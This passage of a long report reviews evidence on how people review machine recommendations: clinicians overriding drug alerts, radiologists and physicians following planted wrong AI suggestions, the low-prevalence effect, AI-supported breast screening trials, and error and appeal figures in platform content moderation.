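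The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them in total, so the alerts themselves hardly left clinicians short of time. The 5% of clinicians who received the most alerts averaged 169 a month. The study's figures imply that they spent about 4.7 seconds on each alert, compared with about 4.9 seconds for everyone else. This rough comparison does not account for differences in the types of alert, but it gives no sign that clinicians with many more alerts rushed through them.

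Alerts that required a typed reply or a choice from a menu stayed open longest, for a median of six to seven seconds. An institution could require such responses to slow reviewers down, but the researchers did not test whether the extra seconds led to better decisions.

### When overriding is right

A high override rate does not necessarily mean that doctors are negligent, because often most of the alerts do not call for action. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. For the rest, doctors were already dealing with the problem or the alert was not relevant to the patient.

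Suppose a doctor receives 1,100 alerts and 100 of them deserve action. A perfect doctor would override the other 1,000, or 91% of all the alerts. A doctor who overrides 95% accepts only 55, and so overrides at least 45 of the 100 that deserved action. The override rate therefore has the same weakness as the approval rate.

Many irrelevant alerts come from software that lacks information about the patient or applies its rules too broadly. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a hospital where one pair of blood-thinning drugs accounted for 49.8% of the alerts that the system classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of very severe alerts, and the pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. In *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) found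 that 38.2% of the recorded reactions behind opioid allergy alerts did not involve the immune system. Some were stomach upsets.

Other studies are much less reassuring. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) examined more than 16,000 interaction alerts and separated out the most serious. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied clinics that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. The table compares their results with those for the kidney alerts.

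| Study | Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edrees and colleagues | All drug interactions | Nearly 96% | 45.4% |
| Edrees and colleagues | High-priority interactions | 87% | 0.5% |
| Slight and colleagues | Screened drug interactions | 60% | 68.2% |
| *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* | Kidney-related | 78.2% | 29.4% |

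The overrides of high-priority alerts are the most worrying. Doctors overrode these alerts a little less often than interaction alerts in general, so they distinguished between the two to some extent, but they still overrode most of the high-priority ones. We would expect this if doctors had learned from many irrelevant alerts that alerts are not worth reading, and treated the important ones the same way.

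Judgments about which overrides are appropriate vary widely, though. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts considered between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Experts within each study usually agreed closely, but they were applying the same criteria, so their agreement does not show that the criteria were right. An override that breaks a guideline may also cause no injury. Wong, Amato and Seger (2017), in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, found that most overrides in intensive care were appropriate and harmless, while Edrees and colleagues found 5.1 drug injuries per 100 overrides.

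Overrides are hard to count accurately. A doctor may dismiss an alert and lower the dose later, which a count of clicks would miss. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that measured acceptance both by counting clicks and by checking patients' charts. In one, acceptance was 18% by clicks and 47% by charts. Clicks can also overstate acceptance. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that some doctors cancel an order after an alert and then enter it again. The reasons doctors enter for overriding alerts are also unreliable. Hussain and colleagues cite evidence that when prescribers overrode an alert and said they would monitor the patient, the records showed monitoring only 36% of the time.

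With so many measures in use, researchers often discuss alert fatigue without establishing whether anyone has it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a way researchers could measure. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which assumes the link that Bryant and colleagues did not find. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

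Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this definition, but it is better than counting overrides because it doesn't classify a doctor who learns to dismiss useless alerts as fatigued. By this definition, a single high override rate is not evidence of fatigue. The declines in responses to the depression and trial-recruitment alerts are closer to such evidence, although neither study established that the missing responses would have been appropriate.

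### What cutting and ranking alerts achieved

The obvious remedy is to remove unnecessary alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The rate could fall that much without pharmacists paying more attention to the remaining alerts. If they override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 of those 930, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%. They would heed no more of the important alerts than before, though they would save time and face fewer interruptions.

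Comparisons between systems also favour fewer, better-chosen alerts, but they don't prove that such alerts change behaviour. The acceptance rate was 40% at the clinics that Slight and colleagues studied, where the alerts had been screened, and about 5% at the hospitals that Bryant and colleagues studied. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) found that a commercial system produced much higher rates of both alerts and overrides than an older one. But Bryant and colleagues found override rates as high as those a decade earlier, despite intensive local efforts to reduce alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) still describes override rates that can exceed 90%.

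Hospitals are often reluctant to switch alerts off, because any alert might one day prevent an injury. Some alerts are easy choices for removal. After surveying its physicians for *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, one hospital removed two types of alert that were not critical to safety, including one that only told physicians they were prescribing a powerful drug. Removing warnings can also go too far. Hussain and colleagues describe a 1997 plane crash in which control tower staff had disabled a low-altitude alarm because it gave so many false warnings.

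Hospitals can also rank alerts by risk, which designers call tiering. A serious interaction might interrupt the doctor with a pop-up, while a minor one appears as a note that the doctor can ignore. Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of alert design and found no sign that prescribers accepted a larger overall share of alerts when systems used tiering, required a reason for each override, or offered a shortcut to correct the order.

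Overall acceptance is a slightly unfair measure of tiering, which could succeed without raising it, by making doctors notice the most serious alerts and letting them skip the rest. Hussain and colleagues excluded studies that reported results only for the most urgent alerts, because researchers might have published only their most flattering figures. That was a reasonable precaution, but it means their review cannot show whether tiering protects patients from the worst mistakes.

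A stricter option is a hard stop, which prevents the doctor from placing the order or makes overriding the alert very time-consuming. Doctors cannot dismiss a hard stop out of habit, but Hussain and colleagues note that hard stops have sometimes kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time. Hard stops are therefore suitable only where the software is almost never wrong.

The one change that appeared to increase acceptance was matching alerts to people's roles, for example by sending some to a pharmacist, who could then advise the prescriber. The evidence is thin, because only four of the 22 studies that measured acceptance from patients' charts used pharmacists in this way, and those four mostly covered specialised areas such as antibiotics and kidney dosing. Still, there are good reasons to expect it to work. A pharmacist can discard irrelevant alerts before they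 reach the doctor, and doctors will find it harder to dismiss a colleague who calls about a particular patient than a pop-up.

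## Doctors reading scans and diagnosing with AI advice

Most drug alerts interrupt doctors who have already chosen a drug. Software that rates a scan or suggests a diagnosis advises on the judgment itself, which is closer to what a reviewer sees in an approval queue. Medical imaging is also useful for studying reviewers because biopsies and follow-up eventually show which patients had the disease, so researchers can count the errors that doctors missed.

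### Wrong suggestions about scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for reporting breast scans. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a category for each scan, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

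| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures slightly overstate how often radiologists followed wrong suggestions, since a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion and then chose a different wrong category still counted as incorrect. The comparison also combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

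*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals, partly because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. The product also gave wrong suggestions much more often than a hospital would probably tolerate. However, as with the flight simulators, rarer errors might have made the radiologists even less suspicious.

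*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as clear without the AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

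With only 30 readings per group, the result for the experts could be due to chance. It could also be due to the kind of advice. The AI marked a particular spot, which an expert could inspect and dismiss, whereas a BI-RADS category rates the whole scan. The icing experiment with pilots fits this second explanation, because wrong commands did more harm than wrong reports of where the ice was.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

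Doctors now also get advice from language models, which can justify a wrong diagnosis in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half received the model's original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

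The physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Those averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the physicians did as well as the other group on those three, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. They would then have resisted bad advice more often than the radiologists did, perhaps because they had other resources and could ignore the model. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the errors probably had a larger effect on those who did than the averages suggest.

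The training clearly did not protect the doctors fully. It may still have helped, but the trial cannot show this because it had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals which suggests that it can be, since wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy below what they achieved without AI.

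Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who simply deferred to the model should have come much closer to its score. Telling doctors to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to reject even more correct advice. They need a better way to tell good advice from bad, not just a different threshold for accepting it.

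### Rare targets are easier to miss

Between a quarter and a half of the cases in these experiments had planted errors. Real errors are usually much rarer, and there is good evidence that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in a 2005 laboratory search task that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Other laboratories have since replicated the effect several times.

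When targets are rare, people seem to demand stronger evidence before they report one and to stop searching sooner. Some of the misses may be slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare and that letting them correct hasty responses removes many of the misses.

Slips are a less likely explanation for errors by radiologists writing a report about a patient. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested 14 radiologists in a busy hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to routine screening, slowly enough that cancers still made up about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer.

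The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, so those seven were visible to a radiologist who expected to find something.

The radiologists were readier to report cancer in the laboratory than at work, but this does not fully explain the difference. They raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% at work. That change alone should have cut their misses from 30% to about 23%. Their misses fell further than that, so they seem to have searched better in the laboratory too, though the estimate is rough because there were only 50 healthy cases. Knowing that they were in a study may have helped, even though no real patient's treatment depended on it.

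*Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the research team's article in Scientific American, estimates that the rarity of cancer could explain about half of the cases that screening misses. It adds that people have little voluntary control over this effect, so reminding them how much each case matters is unlikely to remove it.

People can also miss a rare type of target in a queue that contains plenty of other targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a game with 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly catches a familiar type of bad recommendation may therefore miss an unusual one.

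Planting errors should counter the effect by making targets more common. In a simulated screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that extra fake targets led people to find more of the real ones but almost tripled their false alarm rate, to about 20%. Participants became more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one. In an approval queue, a similar false alarm rate would mean refusing about one good recommendation in five. There is therefore better evidence for using planted errors to measure reviewers' performance than to improve it.

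All of this evidence comes from people searching images. Reviewing a written recommendation takes a different skill, because the reviewer has to follow an argument and check facts. When errors are rare, such a reviewer would probably still demand more evidence before deciding that a recommendation is wrong, and stop checking sooner, since both are sensible when errors are unlikely.

### What happens when the machine improves

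People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. For institutions that rely on human review, this means that as a machine improves and makes fewer errors, reviewers become more likely to miss each error that remains.

| Bad recommendations per 1,000 | Share missed | Caught by the reviewer | Missed by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
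| 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

As the machine improves, the catch rate falls from 93% to 70%, but the number of errors that get through also falls, from 35 to 3. A lower catch rate therefore does not mean the whole system has become less safe. If a machine's errors halve, the number missed rises only if the miss rate more than doubles.

The danger is that the institution might give the improved machine more consequential decisions because it assumes reviewers still catch 93% of the mistakes. Reviewers also do more work for each error they catch, since they now read 1,000 items to stop seven errors.

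The calculation assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to spot than the earlier ones. But as a machine improves, its obvious mistakes may disappear first, leaving those that would also fool a person.

Some screening software already concentrates cancers in this way by scoring each mammogram from 1 to 10, so hospitals can devote more attention to the scans that score 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that an older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer version to 93.5%. The share of these cancers left among the lower-scoring scans fell from 12.9% to 6.5%, so a radiologist reading those scans has even less reason to expect one. The two versions gave the top score to similar shares of the cancers that appeared between screening rounds after a clear result (45.0% and 44.5%), so the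 newer version was better mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

A message that a scan is clear may further discourage searching. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had 152 non-experts look for simulated cancers that appeared in one mammogram in ten. Some participants saw a computer message only when the system flagged cancer, while others saw a message with every scan, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". The system gave the right message for about two-thirds of the scans. Participants relied on it too much in every version, but they missed fewer cancers when it showed only warnings and worded them in definite terms. An approval queue attaches the equivalent of an all-clear to every item, because each recommendation implies that the action is justified.

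Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, observed effects of both cancer's rarity and machine advice on radiologists. They used 758 Swedish mammograms from ordinary screening, half from women with cancer. The original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. Study radiologists who read this cancer-rich set without AI found 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Unlike the original radiologists, they had no earlier scans for comparison, so rarity cannot fully explain the difference.

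Six weeks later, the same radiologists read the set with an AI whose threshold matched ordinary screening. They now found 75% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the healthy women. They missed 39 cancers that they had previously detected and detected 16 that they had previously missed. In individual readings, they changed from suspicious to clear 168 times and from clear to suspicious six times. About a third of the changes to clear were wrong.

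With the AI, the doctors wrongly recalled 71 fewer healthy women but missed 23 more cancers, so their overall accuracy improved. But the AI also moved their threshold for recalling women towards its own, which suited a population where cancer is rare rather than the set of scans they were reading. Any institution that sets how readily its software recommends action may also be setting its reviewers' threshold for acting.

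### Fast readings and tired nurses

Machine advice can change how long doctors look at a scan, even when their workload stays the same. In the Swedish study, average decision time fell from 21 seconds to 13 when the radiologists had the AI. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports a smaller change for chest X-rays. AI cut reading time by 1.5 seconds per scan, and only on scans it classified as clear, which saved about 7.8 hours over 18,680 X-rays.

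These studies show that radiologists spend less effort where the machine finds nothing, which is efficient if the machine is right. The studies did not vary how many scans each radiologist read, so they are not evidence about heavy workloads. In the hospital experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists did much better when they read 100 cases in about three hours than when the same cases arrived a few at a time over nine months. This is a small reason to doubt that a long session is always the main problem, but it does not rule out a decline within the three hours or at the end of a ten-hour shift.

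Several studies in other parts of medicine report that doctors decide differently as the day goes on. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites findings that doctors prescribed more antibiotics later in their shifts and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. At an orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, but argue that many such studies cannot rule out differences between early and late patients. They also argue that researchers who have not fixed their analysis in advance can interpret almost any pattern as fatigue.

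Their own study looked at nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone. The researchers registered their predictions before they had access to the data. If decision fatigue was real, they expected tired nurses to fall back on their usual rating for that type of problem, and also to rate calls as more urgent to be safe.

The nurses' schedules created a natural experiment. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just started, and the system assigned them calls from the same pool in nearly random order. The morning nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about four calls for the afternoon nurses.

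The tired nurses made almost the same decisions as the comparison group. Across 9,648 calls, their urgency ratings were about 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale. A second test compared calls just before and after a break, and the small differences were in the opposite direction to the prediction. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

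The researchers also showed how easily they could have reached the opposite conclusion. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 19.3% at around six in the evening. Evening callers may have more urgent problems, and ordinary clinics are closed by then, so the increase is not necessarily a sign of fatigue.

This is stronger evidence than a simple time-of-day pattern, and it makes a large, general effect of decision fatigue hard to believe. It is less conclusive about mistakes, because the study measured how urgent the ratings were and how often nurses chose their usual one, but not whether the ratings were right. Tired nurses could have made more errors in both directions without changing either measure. The nurses also had software to guide them through symptoms, and a typical shift involved about 21 conversations. Someone who spends seven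 hours approving files at 36 seconds each makes 700 decisions, with no patient on the line to hold their attention. Andersson and colleagues do not rule out effects that depend on the setting. In the disputed studies of tired judges, it is also hard to separate fatigue from the order of cases.

### Breast screening with AI support

AI has done well in real breast screening, despite the results of the experiments with wrong suggestions. The largest randomised test is MASAI, a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each Swedish mammogram. In the AI group, the software sent scans with risk scores of 1 to 9 to one radiologist and scans with a score of 10 to two. It also marked suspicious areas on the scans.

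Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

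Cancers that appeared between screening rounds are a stricter test, because they include those that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial showed that AI support was not substantially worse on this measure, but the 12% improvement could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers detected with AI might never have caused harm. Still, the trial gives no sign that any harm from radiologists deferring to the AI outweighed its benefits.

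*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared about 261,000 women in Germany whose screening involved AI with about 201,000 whose screening did not. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, although the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

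The German system included an alert that its designers call a safety net. The radiologist read the scan first, and if they judged it clear but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the alert prompted them to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. After further discussion among colleagues, 541 of the women were recalled and 204 were diagnosed with cancer. The radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, so they were plainly not following the AI automatically, though some of the women whose alerts they rejected may have had cancer.

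Of the 154,891 scans that the AI had tagged as normal, radiologists still referred 8,032 for discussion. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, about one for every 7,700 scans. These recalls found one cancer for every 95 women, compared with about one for every three recalled after an AI alert. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Human review therefore added very little where the AI was most confident, although without it those 20 women's cancers would have been missed at that screening.

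Unlike in simple approval, a radiologist using the German safety net commits to a view before the alert appears, so the AI can flag a possible oversight but cannot shape the first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI found a scan suspicious, it went to a group discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. This arrangement detected cancer better than the usual two readers did. MASAI's radiologists could see the AI's marks as they read, so independent reading cannot explain all of AI's success in screening.

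Sorting the scans probably helped too, because it put many of the cancers into a smaller group, where they were less rare and two radiologists looked for them. In an approval queue, by contrast, one person often spends the same few seconds on a doubtful recommendation as on a routine one.

In all of these programmes, radiologists could also examine the original images, so they had evidence independent of the machine. Agreeing with a warning usually led to another test, which could correct a mistake before treatment began. The Swedish researchers followed the women for two years, so they learned about many of the cancers that screening had missed. By contrast, an agency that approves a machine's recommendation to stop someone's benefits may learn of a mistake only if that person appeals.

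## Content moderators reviewing posts flagged by software

Social media companies learn about some of their mistakes because millions of users appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to publish figures on removals and complaints at least every six months. Content moderation therefore has far more public data than most kinds of machine-assisted review, but very little of it shows how well human moderators do their job. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists the accuracy and error rate of automated systems among the things platforms must report, but no equivalent measures for human moderators.

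### From flag to removal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes a typical process. Software compares new posts with known violations and estimates how likely other posts are to break the rules. It removes many posts and sends others to moderators, who also handle reports from users. The software puts the most serious, fastest-spreading and most probable violations first. A moderator who finds a violation records which policy the post broke. The person who posted it can appeal, and so can someone whose report Facebook rejected.

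In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts and similar items in the EU, 81% of them automatically. The automated share was 99% for spam but 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement, where a decision often depends on who is speaking to whom.

Moderators therefore tend to see the cases that are difficult for software. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), for example, describes a video-labelling system that accepts the model's label when the model's score is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and people label everything in between. These labels train other models and do not trigger removals by themselves. This makes better use of people's time than asking them to approve everything, but nobody sees the model's confident mistakes unless they turn up in a later quality check or an appeal.

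Meta also uses language models to take posts out of the human review queue when it is sure they break no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If we treat each flag as a recommendation to remove a post, this makes bad recommendations rarer in the queue. Moderators may then miss a larger share of the harmless posts that remain, just as radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare.

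Moderators' decisions also become training data for the software. If they defer to a mistaken flag, the software can relearn the mistake from what looks like independent human judgment.

### Workloads and targets

Platforms rarely publish how many posts each moderator reviews, and the best-known figures come from journalists. Casey Newton reported in The Verge in 2019 that a Facebook moderator at a contractor in Phoenix, Arizona, spent less than 30 seconds on each item and reviewed up to 400 a day. Time magazine reported in 2022 that a contractor in Nairobi expected Facebook moderators to take about 50 seconds per item.

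More recent official figures give only a rough lower limit on moderators' workload. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today. It removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review. That leaves about 6.1 million removals involving a person, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. The true number of reviews must be much higher, because moderators also review posts they decide to leave up.

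Meta is also cutting back on human review. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI already did half of the company's content review in June. Staff cuts may not increase each remaining moderator's workload, since software takes over some of the work, but difficult posts probably make up a larger share of what moderators review.

Contractors also have to meet accuracy targets. Newton reported that Facebook wanted moderators in Phoenix to reach 95%, and that auditors checked 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions a moderator made each week. This is a very small sample for judging one person. With 55 decisions checked, a moderator who is 95% accurate will fall below the target in about half of all weeks by chance.

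An accuracy target can reward moderators for agreeing with the software, since they can meet it by confirming every flag when 95% of the flags are right. A speed target makes this more tempting, because careful reading takes time and improves accuracy only slightly. An audit could discourage it by separately scoring moderators on posts the software wrongly flagged, which would measure how often they catch its mistakes.

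### How many removals are mistakes

Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024. When it announced changes to its moderation in January 2025, it estimated that one to two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) adds that this estimate excluded large spam attacks, and that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March. Meta achieved this partly by waiting for users to report less serious violations instead of searching for them automatically. Removing fewer posts reduces the number of mistakes even if the remaining decisions are no better.

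Meta now publishes its precision, the share of removed content that broke its rules. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta has also described its error rate as less than 0.1%, but this is the number of mistaken removals divided by everything people post, including the vast majority of posts that nobody would consider removing (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026).

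To estimate precision, Meta has people relabel a sample of removed content. Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that these people also make mistakes, so two may check the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. This is much better evidence than appeals, because the sample includes removals that nobody appealed. However, the estimate combines decisions by moderators and software, and it does not count violations that Meta failed to remove.

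Meta estimates how much violating content stays up with a separate measure, prevalence, which also depends on human labels. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes to how reviewers worked. Differences in how people apply the rules can therefore change the estimate by about half, even when users post the same things.

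Averages also count all mistakes equally, though losing a campaign page shortly before an election does far more harm than losing a holiday photo. Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that in autumn 2026 Meta restricted content from Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida, and blamed errors in its systems each time.

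### Why an appeal reversal rate is not an error rate

The European Commission announced in February 2026 that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users had appealed since the Digital Services Act took effect. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 across the largest platforms that disclosed outcomes. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints, and YouTube in 9.6%.

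Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a self-graded error rate. But the rate covers only decisions that someone challenged, and users are much more willing to challenge some decisions than others. The Facebook figures for the first half of 2025 show how much this matters.

| Reason for removal | Removals made automatically | Complaints that led to restoration | Restored items as a share of removals |
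|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 99% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |
| All removals | 81% | 35% | 3.3% |

Complaints about cybersecurity removals succeeded about eight times as often as complaints about hateful conduct removals. Yet Facebook restored the same share of removed items in both categories, because users complained about 21% of removals for hateful conduct and fewer than 3% of those for cybersecurity. The last column is approximate, since some complaints concerned posts that Facebook had removed before January. It also leaves out mistakes nobody challenged.

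TikTok's figures are compatible, although they look even more contradictory. In the half-year when it reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints, it reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions had been confirmed as correct, according to Social Media Today. Suppose software removes 1,000 videos, 24 of them by mistake. If 20 of the wronged users complain, along with 23 people whose videos did break the rules, TikTok will reverse its decision in nearly half of the complaints even though 97.6% of the removals were right.

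Meta reports a similar measure for its software, the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, but for ordinary Facebook content it ranged across EU languages from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined figure therefore probably includes other kinds of action that Meta rarely reverses. Meta cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored."

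People who report a post can also appeal when a platform leaves it up. Facebook changed its decision in about 10% of these appeals about ordinary posts in the first half of 2025. Users can then turn to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). According to Courthouse News, it reviewed more than 1,400 refusals to remove reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them overall and 61% of Facebook's.

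Those figures do not show that platforms get most hate-speech decisions wrong. Very few users take a case this far, and those who do probably have unusually strong cases. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes submitted to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, compared with about 45 million internal complaints with known outcomes. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* also reports that, across all types of dispute, some of the Appeals Centre's early decisions went against platforms by default because the platforms had not sent it the content. Still, the independent reviewers' frequent disagreement with platforms is a reason not to treat the platforms' own appeal decisions as correct.

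The underlying data have problems too. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined eight platforms' first reports in the EU's new standard format and found problems with all of them. Some platforms' summary reports conflicted with their entries in the EU's database of individual decisions. Earlier research cited in the paper found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but did not describe those decisions as fully automated in the database.

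### Comparing moderators with software

Moderators and software decide about different posts, so the table's complaint success rates are not a fair comparison of their reliability. Complaints succeeded much less often for bullying, which people mostly handle, than for nudity, which software mostly handles, but recognising a naked body is a different task from telling whether an insult is a joke between friends. Software also acts alone mainly on posts it can classify with high confidence. Moderators receive the rest, so even a skilled moderator could make more mistakes than the software.

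*Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of the EU's database, found that automated decisions tended to be faster than manual ones and to apply uniformly across Europe, while manual decisions more often applied only to particular countries. A manual decision may, for instance, require someone to consider national law.

A fair comparison would give people and software the same posts and check both against a careful independent judgment. Meta may have done something like this. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta said its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations in its latest tests. If people wrongly removed 10% of the posts they acted on, a 13% reduction would lower that to 8.7%. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages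 other than English. Both accounts could be accurate, since the systems could do better than people on average but worse in some languages.

### Do people defer to wrong labels?

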